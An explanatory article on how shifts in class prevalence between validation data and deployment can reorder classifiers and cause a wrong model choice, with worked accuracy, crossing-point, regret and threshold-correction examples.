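# Why choosing a classifier on a validation set can fail when class prevalence changes

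## Validation sets, class prevalence and prior probability shift

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "infected" or "not infected" for a patient. Teams usually train several classifiers, score each on a validation set of labelled data kept out of training, and deploy the one that scores highest. This step, called model selection, assumes that the cases in deployment resemble those in the validation set. The assumption commonly fails when there is a change in class prevalence, the share of cases that belong to each class. For example, infected people might make up 5% of the patients in the validation set but 30% of the patients in a clinic during an outbreak. The classifier that scored highest may then be the wrong one to use, even though the classifiers have not changed and were scored correctly.

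### Choosing a model on held-out data

During training, a learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, until the model's outputs fit a set of labelled examples, the training set. The team has to fix other settings, the hyperparameters, in advance, such as how large a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment or how strongly it penalises complicated solutions. Each combination of hyperparameter values yields a different model, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) used k-nearest neighbours, which labels a case by a vote among the k most similar training cases. Five values of k and two ways of weighting the votes gave them ten candidate models. For logistic regression they also varied how heavily each class counts during training, which pushes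 the classifier towards one kind of mistake or the other.

A team cannot tell which candidate classifier is best from performance on the training set, because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, warn that error measured on the training cases is an optimistic estimate, sometimes by a wide margin. The team therefore sets aside part of its labelled data, the validation set, before training begins. Each candidate labels the validation cases, and the team chooses the one with the highest score. A common score is accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly. Many teams repeat the split several times, a method called cross-validation, so that the result does not depend on one division of the data.

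Careful teams also keep a third portion of the data, the test set, to measure the chosen classifier once at the end. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers often reuse the same data over many rounds of development, which leaks information from the test set into training and makes the reported performance less realistic.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) treats measuring a model's performance and choosing between models as separate subtasks. A validation score can overstate how well a classifier will perform in deployment and still lead to the right choice, as long as it overstates the other candidates' performance by about as much.

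The team wants to know the generalization error, which the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define as the expected loss on a random future example. Held-out data estimate this error as a poll estimates an election result, and the estimate is good if the people polled come from the electorate that will vote. In machine learning, this condition is the IID assumption that labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

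A random split of the data guarantees that the training and validation cases come from the same source, but not that the deployment cases do, and re-splitting cannot reveal a difference. Dockès and colleagues add that even a dataset from another team may be little help, because if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will have too few of them. The problem may also go unnoticed after deployment because, as Castro and colleagues note, the new cases arrive without true labels, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess.

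### Prevalence and the confusion table

The prevalence of a class in a dataset is the fraction of cases with that label (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*). With two classes, the positive class is by convention the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as infected patients, spam or malicious files. If its prevalence is p in the validation data and q in deployment, the prevalence of the negative class is 1 − p in the validation data and 1 − q in deployment.

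Suppose a validation set holds 1,000 patients, 200 of them infected, so that p = 0.20. A confusion table sorts the classifier's decisions by the true class. The counts here are invented:

| | Infected (200) | Not infected (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the patient | 160 true positives | 80 false positives |
| Classifier passes the patient | 40 false negatives | 720 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier flags, which in the table is 160 of 200, or 0.80. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unflagged, 720 of 800, or 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, 80 of 800, or 0.10, and always equals 1 − TNR. In medicine, the TPR is called sensitivity and the TNR is called specificity. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right,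 880 of 1,000, or 0.88.

Each of the three rates is calculated within a single column of the table, while prevalence describes the relative sizes of the columns. Some common measures depend on both. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, is 160 out of 240 in the table, or about 67%. If 500 of the next 1,000 patients were infected and the rates held, the classifier would flag about 400 infected and 50 healthy patients, and precision would rise to 89% even though the classifier had not improved. In screening, precision usually falls instead. Pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, affects fewer than 1% of people in a typical screening population. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of the field, estimates that at this prevalence an algorithm with 90% specificity raises about ten false alarms for every true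 case.

### The formal definition

Let X stand for the features of a case, meaning whatever the classifier receives as input, and Y for its class. Let P be the probability distribution behind the labelled data and Q the distribution behind the deployment data. Prior probability shift consists of two conditions, here in the form that Volpi and colleagues give them:

1. P(Y) ≠ Q(Y): the class prevalences differ.
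2. P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y): within each class, the features have the same distribution as before.

The word "prior" refers to the probability of a class before anyone looks at the features. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists many other names for prior probability shift, including "label shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift". It gives the example of a program that learned to read handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and is then given binary numbers written by the same people. The prevalence of every digit from 2 to 9 drops to zero, while the zeros and ones look the same as before.

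Although the second condition holds the distribution of features within each class fixed, the overall mix of features, P(X), changes, because a clinic with more infected patients sees more fevers. The probability of a class given the features, P(Y|X), also changes, which is easier to overlook. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a flu outbreak, when a coughing patient is more likely to have flu even if flu produces the same cough as ever. González and colleagues remark that, at first glance, P(Y|X) should stay the same, since what it means to belong to a class has not changed.

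Researchers usually distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift and concept shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model built on younger patients and applied to an older population. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, and their example is a revised treatment protocol that changes what a given set of patient features implies. Prior probability shift also changes P(Y|X), but only because the prevalence changes. Butler and colleagues think that mixtures of these shifts are more common in healthcare than any pure form.

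### When the class causes the features

Whether the second condition is plausible depends largely on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. Diseases cause symptoms, and if an infection produces fever in seven out of ten people, there is no obvious reason for that proportion to change just because more people have caught it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming this condition when the label causes the inputs, and gives diagnosis as its example. Learning to predict a cause from its effects is called anticausal learning.

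Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives an example of the opposite case: predicting lung cancer in five years' time from smoking habits today. The habits come first and contribute to the disease. If a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk attached to a given habit stays the same, so the natural model is covariate shift, even though the number of future cancers will also change.

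Castro and colleagues propose a test for images, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If a skin lesion's label is a laboratory diagnosis from a biopsy, editing the image would not have changed it, so the disease counts as the cause of the image and the task is anticausal. If a dermatologist labelled the same lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye, editing the image could have changed the label, so the image counts as the cause of the label. Two datasets of similar images can therefore require different assumptions. The test is sometimes hard to apply. For example, a label extracted from a radiology report may reflect the scan, or it may reflect a blood test that the radiologist had also seen. Godau and colleagues include a check of the causal direction in the first step of their procedure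 for adapting image classifiers to a new prevalence.

Even when the class plausibly causes the features, a difference in prevalence is not always prior probability shift. In *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*, heart attacks account for 25.1% of cases in PTB-XL and 4.3% in Chapman, two public collections of heart recordings. But the collections use different diagnostic codes, and the translation between them counts abnormal Q-waves, a feature of the trace, as heart attacks in Chapman. Part of the difference therefore comes from what the label means, which violates the condition that the distribution of features within each class stays the same.

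### How the prevalence comes to differ

An epidemic is the textbook cause of a change in prevalence. Volpi and colleagues imagine a team that must choose its classifier with data from before an outbreak and then apply it to batches of patients in which the share of infected people rises from one batch to the next. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses dengue as its motivating example, with an existing classifier based on measurements that include temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count. Dengue prevalence can change quickly with the season or an outbreak, and the proportion of patients with dengue is expected to rise while the symptoms of patients with and without the disease stay the same. Less dramatic changes, such as public health measures and demographic shifts, also alter disease prevalence, according to *Statistically Valid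 Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

Dockès and colleagues think an even more frequent cause is that the team, or whoever collected its data, chose the prevalence. A case-control study recruits people who have a disease and a comparison group who do not, often in similar numbers, so half of the sample may be ill even if the disease affects one person in a hundred. Developers also change the prevalence when they discard examples of a common class. Storkey explains that collecting enough examples of a rare class might require more data in total than a team can process, and that extra examples of the common class add little because that class is already easy to characterise. He calls the result dataset shift "by design". A validation set that the team splits off from such a sample has the same artificial prevalence as the training set.

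How much the team knows about q then depends on how the data were sampled. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, observes that if the full collection was a random sample of the deployment population and the team later thinned out the majority class, the original proportions are the deployment proportions, and the team can look them up. A case-control study has no such record because it does not start from a random sample of the population.

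Prevalence can differ greatly between training and deployment even when nobody has deliberately balanced the classes. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that 48.4% of the images in the system's training data were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital where it was tested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR in one number, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. The change in prevalence cannot explain all of that fall, because the system's developers also list different scanners, a different mix of diseases and the extra clinical information available to the hospital's radiologists.

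The other common case is detecting rare events caused by an adversary, such as fraud, spam and attacks on computer systems. People who build test sets want plenty of attacks in them, and the real-world rate is different and hard to estimate. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, use the term "spatial bias" for unrealistic proportions of malicious and harmless software in such evaluations. The estimates they gathered put malware at roughly 6% to 10% of Android apps, while a 2023 analysis of AndroZoo, a large research archive of apps, found 16.3%. They chose 10% for their own data and cautioned against treating that figure as universal. Malware is not always the minority, since most software download events are malicious. Datasets for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, can also have unrealistic proportions. One used in *Passing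 the Test You Trained On* (2026) has 2,435 attacks and 1,200 harmless texts, but a detector that screens everything an agent's tools return sees a much larger share of harmless text.

Attack rates also change over time. Tasche notes that the share of spam in daily email varies considerably, and so does what the spam looks like, which would break the second condition as well as the first. If the second condition holds and only the class proportions change, each candidate keeps the TPR and TNR that the team measured on the validation set. Each candidate's accuracy still depends on the class proportions, but some depend on them more than others, so a different candidate may become the most accurate.

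## How a change in prevalence reorders classifiers

Accuracy is an average of the TPR and the TNR, weighted by prevalence. A candidate with a high TNR can therefore have the best accuracy when positives are rare but fall behind one with a higher TPR when they are common.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

A classifier can be right in two ways: it flags a positive or it passes a negative. If a share q of the cases is positive, correctly flagged positives make up q × TPR of all cases and correctly passed negatives make up (1 − q) × TNR. Adding them gives

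accuracy at prevalence q = q × TPR + (1 − q) × TNR

which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe as a prevalence-weighted mean of the two class-wise rates. The classifier in the earlier confusion table had a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90. At that table's prevalence of 20%, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.88, the same as the direct count. At 50% the same classifier would have an accuracy of 0.85.

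When positives are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the TNR. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a rule that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 0.990 when 1% of cases are positive, because its TNR of 1 gets 99% of the weight and its TPR of 0 gets 1%.

The formula helps a team predict deployment accuracy only if the TPR and TNR from the validation set still hold in deployment. Under prior probability shift they do. The classifier's decision depends only on a patient's symptoms, and infected patients have the same mix of symptoms in deployment as in the validation set. A fixed classifier therefore flags the same share of them, so its TPR stays the same. The same argument applies to healthy patients and the TNR. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proves this as a lemma for any number of classes and any fixed classifier, even one that is inaccurate or uncalibrated.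 Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, reach the same result by writing the TPR as the classifier's average decision over the positive cases, an expression that does not include the prevalence.

The lemma applies only to a fixed classifier, so a team that retrains a candidate or moves its threshold has to measure the rates again. Every class that occurs in deployment must also occur in the validation data, because the team cannot measure a rate for a missing class. Under the lemma, the true rates stay the same in deployment, but the team has only estimates of them.

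### Where two classifiers cross

Suppose a team has two candidate classifiers for detecting an infection. Classifier A flags fewer patients, with a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.98. Classifier B has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.90. These numbers are invented. The table shows the mistakes each classifier would make on 1,000 patients.

| | A, 10% infected | B, 10% infected | A, 50% infected | B, 50% infected |
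|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed infections | 40 | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms | 18 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| All errors | 58 | 100 | 210 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% |

When 10% of patients are infected, A is ahead by 4.2 percentage points. When 50% are infected, B is ahead by 11. A misses four in ten infected patients at either prevalence, so among the same number of patients it misses five times as many infected ones at 50% as at 10%.

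Because both rates are fixed, a classifier's accuracy is a straight line when plotted against q. The line starts at the TNR, where nobody is infected, and ends at the TPR, where everybody is. A's line falls from 0.98 to 0.60, and B's is flat at 0.90. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, draw the same lines for error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. They stress the distinction between the prevalence in the training data, in the validation data behind the confusion table, and in deployment. Only the deployment prevalence belongs on the horizontal axis. The training prevalence has already had its effect on the classifier, and the validation prevalence affects how precisely the team can measure each rate but not the true line.

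Two straight lines with different slopes cross once. To find where, set the two accuracies equal:

q × TPR_A + (1 − q) × TNR_A = q × TPR_B + (1 − q) × TNR_B

Collecting the terms for each class gives

(1 − q) × (TNR_A − TNR_B) = q × (TPR_B − TPR_A)

The left side is what A gains over B on healthy patients, and the right side is what B gains over A on infected ones. Solving for q gives the crossing prevalence:

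q* = (TNR_A − TNR_B) / [(TNR_A − TNR_B) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)]

In the example, A and B are equally accurate when prevalence is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.30), or about 21%. Out of every 100 healthy patients, A gets 8 more right than B, and out of every 100 infected patients, B gets 30 more right than A. These differences cancel when there are 15 healthy patients for every 4 infected. The team should use A below 21% prevalence and B above it.

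q* depends on the differences between the two candidates' rates, not on how high the rates are. If both candidates' TPRs were lower by 0.20, q* would still be 21%, though perhaps neither would be worth deploying.

Drummond and Holte found a crossing on real data when they compared two classifiers for credit applications from Japan. One was a decision tree from C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, and the other came from 1R, a much simpler program whose tree uses a single feature. Their error rates are equal at a prevalence of 0.445, and the 1R tree makes fewer errors above that point and the C4.5 tree fewer below it. The dataset's own prevalence is also 0.445, so any change in prevalence would make one classifier better than the other. A second credit dataset, from Germany, has 70% positives. Drummond and Holte think it plausible that neither figure reflects the real share of approved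 applications.

The statistician David Hand had argued that unpredictable conditions in use outweigh small gains in the laboratory. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, agreed in general but made an exception for class ratios and error costs, because a team can compare two classifiers exactly at every possible value of these without knowing which value will apply.

The measured crossing point q* is less exact than the formula suggests. If the validation set has 1,000 patients and 10% of them are infected, A's TPR of 0.60 is estimated from 100 patients and has a standard error of about 0.05, while B's has a standard error of 0.03. The true gap between the two TPRs could easily be 0.20 or 0.40 instead of 0.30, which would put q* at 29% or 17%. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, warn that such errors are often large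 enough to matter when one class is rare. They also show that a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two classifiers on F1, as it can on accuracy.

Accuracy counts a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed infection is five times as bad, each infected patient counts five times, so the crossing moves from 4 infected per 15 healthy to 4 per 75, or about 5% infected. B is then the better choice at 10% infected, even though A is more accurate there. Drummond and Holte account for unequal errors by relabelling the horizontal axis to combine prevalence with the relative weight of each error, which leaves the lines unchanged.

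### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

A change in prevalence can cause two errors that people often confuse, though either can occur without the other. An estimation error occurs when a candidate's validation accuracy differs from its accuracy in deployment. A selection error occurs when the candidate the team chose is not the best one in deployment.

Volpi and colleagues prove the condition for the first. Rearranging the formula, accuracy at prevalence q is TNR + q × (TPR − TNR). The same expression with p in place of q gives the accuracy on the validation set. Subtracting one from the other leaves

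deployment accuracy − validation accuracy = (q − p) × (TPR − TNR)

Under prior probability shift, q differs from p, so the estimate is right only if the TPR equals the TNR, which the three authors consider unlikely in practice. When the infected share rises from 10% to 50%, A's accuracy changes by 0.40 × (−0.38), a drop of 15.2 points. B's accuracy doesn't change, because its TPR and TNR are both 0.90. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes the same special case for medical tests, where overall accuracy equals sensitivity and specificity when the two are equal.

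Godau and colleagues measured how large errors in estimated accuracy can get. They trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks, scored each on a test set with balanced classes, and then applied it to deployment sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy in deployment differed from the balanced score by as much as 0.18. When they first recalibrated the networks for the new prevalence, the difference reached 0.41. The larger difference does not necessarily mean that recalibration failed. A two-class classifier that puts every case in the common class scores 0.50 on balanced data and 0.91 at ten to one, a difference of 0.41. The largest figure may therefore come from a network that had moved close to that rule and become more accurate in deployment as a result. These figures measure estimation errors. The team used one fixed training recipe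 for all tasks and did not choose among candidates, so its results do not show how often a choice would have gone wrong.

Volpi and colleagues offer the proof as the reason why hyperparameters tuned on the old data may be suboptimal on the new, but it has the same limit. It concerns a single classifier, while choosing requires comparing at least two. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, A's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 90.4%. The team's estimate is then 3.8 points too high, but A is still more accurate than B, which has 90.0%. The team picks the wrong classifier only if q* lies between p and q.

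A team can reject the better classifier even when its accuracy estimate for that classifier is right. If it validates at 10% infected, it measures B's accuracy as 90%, which is also B's accuracy in the outbreak, at 50%, and at any other prevalence. The team still wrongly rejects B because it measured A's accuracy as 94.2%, which was correct at 10% infected but is wrong in the outbreak.

A change in prevalence can reorder classifiers only if it changes their accuracies by different amounts. If two classifiers have the same difference between TPR and TNR, their lines of accuracy against prevalence are parallel, and a change in prevalence raises or lowers both accuracies equally. The validation estimates of accuracy are then wrong, but their order is still right.

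### How much the wrong choice costs

Selection regret is the deployment accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. For two candidates it is zero as long as p and q lie on the same side of q*. Once q has passed q*, the regret is the vertical distance between the two lines:

regret = |q − q*| × [(TNR_A − TNR_B) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)]

In the example the bracket is 0.38, so regret grows by 0.38 points of accuracy for each percentage point that prevalence moves past the crossing. The table compares regret with estimation error for five shifts.

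| Prevalence, validation to deployment | Chosen | Validation accuracy | Deployment accuracy | Rival's deployment accuracy | Estimation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | A | 94.2% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 3.8 points | 0 |
| 10% to 30% | A | 94.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 10% to 50% | A | 94.2% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 15.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 50% to 30% | B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 0 | 0 |
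| 50% to 10% | B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 0 | 4.2 points |

A team is least likely to catch the problem in the last row. It could label new cases after deployment, find the 90% accuracy it expected, and conclude that all was well, even though a classifier it had discarded would have made 58 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 100.

For this pair of classifiers, a rise in prevalence can do more damage than a fall, though for other pairs the reverse can be true. A team that chose A at a low prevalence can lose up to 30 points, the gap between the TPRs, if nearly everyone turns out to be infected. A team that chose B on balanced data can lose at most 8, the gap between the TNRs. The regret is zero at q* and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so a shift that only just passes q* does little damage even though it reverses the order.

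### When the validation winner stays the winner

The choice is safe under any shift in prevalence if one candidate has both the higher TPR and the higher TNR, which is called dominance. Its line then lies above the other from end to end. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 0.92 and a TNR of 0.99 would beat both A and B at every prevalence. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett point out that one classifier can be called better overall only if it dominates the other across all conditions. They add that the preferred classifier may depend on the target class distribution even when the goal is plain accuracy, and that experimental comparisons rarely take this into account.

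Model selection tends to produce candidates that do not dominate each other. For two-class problems, Volpi and colleagues trained with four pairs of class weights, ranging from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, as well as with a balanced setting and with no weighting. Such weights trade TPR against TNR, so candidates built this way are almost certain to include crossings.

If neither classifier dominates, the choice is safe as long as the prevalence does not cross q*. A team may be able to establish this without knowing q. A beats B at 10% infected, and q* is higher than 10%, so A also beats B at every lower prevalence. The team therefore only needs to know that the infection will become rarer.

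With more than two candidates, the team has to compare the validation winner with each of the others. The nearest crossing on each side of p marks the limits of the safe range. Suppose the team also has classifier D, with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95. At 10% infected, D has an accuracy of 93.5% and A still wins. But D's line crosses A's at about 13%, so A is now the best choice only up to 13% instead of 21%. D is best from there to 33%, where B takes over. The runner-up in validation is not always the first to overtake the winner, since a candidate with a lower score can cross sooner if its slope differs more from the winner's.

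Some classifiers are not the most accurate at any prevalence, even when no single rival dominates them. Classifier C, with a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.93, is an example when compared only with A and B. It has a higher TPR than A and a higher TNR than B, but it comes second at both 10% and 50% infected. Where A's and B's lines cross, C's accuracy is 88.2%, against 90% for the other two. Since C's line also starts below A's and ends below B's, C is never the most accurate of the three.

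Provost and Fawcett give a way to find by eye the candidates that cannot be the best at any prevalence. A ROC graph shows each classifier as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. The rule that never flags anyone is at the bottom left, and the rule that flags everyone is at the top right. If a string is stretched between these two corners over the top of all the points, the team can discard any candidate that lies below it. This graph is another form of the plot of lines, because each point on it corresponds to one straight line. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains this correspondence for clinical use.

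The comparison should include the two trivial rules, flagging no one and flagging everyone, because they can be more accurate than A or B. Flagging no one ties with B at 90% accuracy when 10% of people are infected, and beats A when fewer than about 3% are. Flagging everyone beats B when more than 90% are infected. Drummond and Holte call the prevalences at which a classifier beats both trivial rules its operating range. They trained C4.5 on samples of a sonar dataset with many different class ratios, and the best tree at each prevalence beat the trivial rules only between 17% and 84%. If the prevalence in deployment falls outside that range, the order of the trained classifiers hardly matters, at least for accuracy.

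### More than two classes

With several classes, each class has a recall, which is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly. The recall of the positive class in a two-class problem is the TPR. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) gives the general formula for accuracy as the sum of the recalls, each weighted by the prevalence of its class. The lemma about fixed rates covers any number of classes, so the recalls stay constant under prior probability shift. Godau and colleagues derive the same sum from expected cost, which equals 1 minus accuracy when every mistake costs the same, and replace the old prevalences with estimates of the new ones.

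Three invented classifiers, F, G and H, sort patients into healthy, flu and pneumonia:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, healthy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Recall, flu | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recall, pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy at 80% healthy, 10% flu, 10% pneumonia | 88.0% | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy at 50% healthy, 40% flu, 10% pneumonia | 77.5% | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy at 50% healthy, 10% flu, 40% pneumonia | 77.5% | 73.5% | 82.0% |

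The share of healthy patients is the same in the last two rows, but the better classifier changes from G to H. To choose between them, the team needs to know how many people have each illness, not just how many are ill.

Every possible mix of three classes can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are populations with only one class. Two classifiers tie along a straight line across the triangle. F and G, for instance, tie wherever 0.10 times the healthy share plus 0.05 times the pneumonia share equals 0.30 times the flu share. These lines divide the triangle into regions, each with its own best classifier, and the same happens in more dimensions when there are more classes. Because one classifier's lead over another changes linearly with the mix, a classifier that is best at two mixes is also best at every mix on the straight line between them, so its region has no holes or separate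 pieces.

Selection is then safe if the deployment mix lies in the same region as the validation mix, or if one candidate has the highest recall for every class. The second condition gets harder to meet as the number of classes grows, since it fails if a rival has higher recall on any class.

Volpi and colleagues note that a similar argument holds for more than two classes, but an estimate can then stay correct after a shift even if the recalls are not all equal. Classifier F scores 77.5% in both of the last two rows despite its unequal recalls, because prevalence shifted from flu to pneumonia and F has the same recall on both.

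Teams often reduce a many-class problem to a series of two-class ones, such as pneumonia against everything else. When class prevalence shifts, the recall for pneumonia stays the same, but the TNR may change. Prati and de Faria give an example with three classes, in which a classifier mistakes a quarter of class 3 for class 1 and never mistakes class 2 for class 1. Class 1 makes up half the population throughout. At first, classes 2 and 3 split the other half equally, and the TNR for class 1 against the rest is 0.875. When class 3 grows to three quarters of the rest, the same classifier's TNR falls to 0.8125. The TNR would have stayed constant if the proportions within the rest had not changed, or if the classifier had mistaken classes 2 and 3 for class 1 equally often.

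*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) states that prior probability shift in the original classes is a different condition from prior probability shift in a two-way grouping of them. A grouped class is a mixture, so its feature distribution changes with the proportions of the original classes in it, even if each original class keeps the same feature distribution.

This affects problems that appear to have only two classes. Among the patients without the infection in the A and B example, suppose 80% are healthy and 20% have flu. B correctly classifies 95% of the healthy patients but only 70% of those with flu, for an overall TNR of 0.90. A correctly classifies 99% and 94%, for a TNR of 0.98. If a flu season raises the flu share among the uninfected to 50%, B's TNR falls to 0.825 and A's only to 0.965. The prevalence at which A and B are equally accurate rises from 21% to about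 32%. At 25% infected, a team relying on the old figure would switch to B and get 84.4% accuracy, when A would have given 87.4%.

Holte named shifts within a class as one of the changes that the straight lines cannot handle. When the class is a mixture of known groups, as here, a team can get around this by recording what share of each true class receives each label, as Prati and de Faria recommend. Those shares do not depend on the mix, so the team can use the ones for healthy patients and flu patients to recompute the TNR for any proportion of the two.

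## When moving the decision threshold is enough

So far, A and B have each had one fixed TPR and TNR. But most classifiers combine a scoring function with a threshold. The scoring function outputs a number for each case, often a predicted probability that the case is positive, and the threshold turns that number into a decision. Most software flags every case that scores above 0.5. A team can move the threshold without retraining the model, but changing the scoring function means training a new one. If a change in prevalence has only made the threshold wrong, the team chose the right model and only needs to correct the threshold.

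### Correcting a predicted probability

Take a patient with symptoms x, and a scoring function that gives the correct probability of infection at the validation prevalence p. The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection, because Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds of infection given x = [P(x | infected) / P(x | not infected)] × [p / (1 − p)]

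The ratio P(x | infected) / P(x | not infected) is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more common these symptoms are among infected people than among everyone else. Under prior probability shift it stays the same, because each class keeps its own distribution of symptoms. Only the prior odds, p / (1 − p), change. Replacing them with the deployment odds gives

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

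If prevalence rises from 10% to 50%, the prior odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so every patient's odds of infection are nine times higher. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.1 had odds of 1:9 and now has odds of 1:1, so infection is now more likely than not for anyone with a prediction above 0.1. The team can make the same decision for every patient by correcting the probabilities and keeping the threshold at 0.5, or by leaving the probabilities alone and lowering the threshold to 0.1. The threshold for the uncorrected probabilities would be 0.21 if prevalence rose only to 30%, and 0.68 if it fell to 5%.

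In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) credits the formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that the logistic regression version dates back to at least 1979. Credit analysts use the formula to adjust a borrower's estimated probability of default when they expect a different share of borrowers to default. Multiplying every probability by the same constant would be simpler, but it can produce probabilities above 1.

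Tasche also points out that the correction is strictly increasing, so it keeps patients in the same order. It therefore doesn't change the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and can't make a scoring function better at telling infected patients from uninfected ones. Tasche describes several other formulas that make the average probability match a given q, each of which is right under a different kind of shift.

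The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a comparison of remedies for rare classes and unequally serious mistakes, recounts Elkan's 2001 result that the threshold should be the probability at which flagging and passing a case have the same expected loss. If a missed infection is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6. If the share of people infected then rises from 10% to 50%, the equivalent threshold on the classifier's original probabilities is about 0.02.

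Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, gives a direct check of the formula. It equals accuracy at 50% prevalence, so setting q to 50% in the formula gives the best threshold for balanced accuracy, which is p. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports this pattern for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify small tables of data. On a chess endgame dataset with 500 labelled examples, of which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were positive, the best threshold was close to the share of positives each time.

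### One scoring function with two thresholds

On a ROC graph, A is the point with an FPR of 0.02 and a TPR of 0.60, and B is the point with an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.90. Lowering the threshold on a single scoring function traces a curve on this graph, called a ROC curve, and one such curve could pass through both points. Suppose one does, so that A is the scoring function with its threshold at 0.5 and B is the same function with its threshold at 0.1.

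A and B then disagree only about patients who score between 0.1 and 0.5. This group contains 30% of infected patients and 8% of uninfected ones. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the group has 30 infected and 72 uninfected people, so A makes fewer errors by flagging none of them. At 50% prevalence, it has 150 infected and 40 uninfected people, so B makes fewer errors by flagging them all.

A and B are the same model with different thresholds, so a team that preferred A at 10% prevalence did not choose the wrong model. In the outbreak, the team loses 11 points of accuracy if it keeps the threshold at 0.5, and recovers them all by moving it to 0.1. The 21% prevalence at which A and B are equally accurate also matters less once the threshold can move, because the corrected threshold there, about 0.29, is at least as accurate as either.

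### When the ROC curves cross

Now suppose that A and B come from different scoring functions, each with two thresholds worth using. The numbers are again invented.

| Scoring function | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Accuracy, 10% infected | Accuracy, 50% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | higher | 0.02 | 0.60 | 94.2% | 79.0% |
| A's | lower | 0.10 | 0.75 | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| B's | higher | 0.02 | 0.45 | 92.7% | 71.5% |
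| B's | lower | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A's scoring function finds more of the infected patients at an FPR of 0.02 and B's finds more at 0.10, so the two ROC curves cross. A team that chose A at 10% prevalence and then corrects its threshold for the outbreak goes from 79.0% to 82.5%, while B's scoring function would have given 90.0%. Moving the threshold recovers 3.5 of the 11 lost points, and recovering the other 7.5 would require switching to B. If one curve had been above the other everywhere, the team could have chosen the scoring function with the higher curve for any prevalence and adjusted only its threshold.

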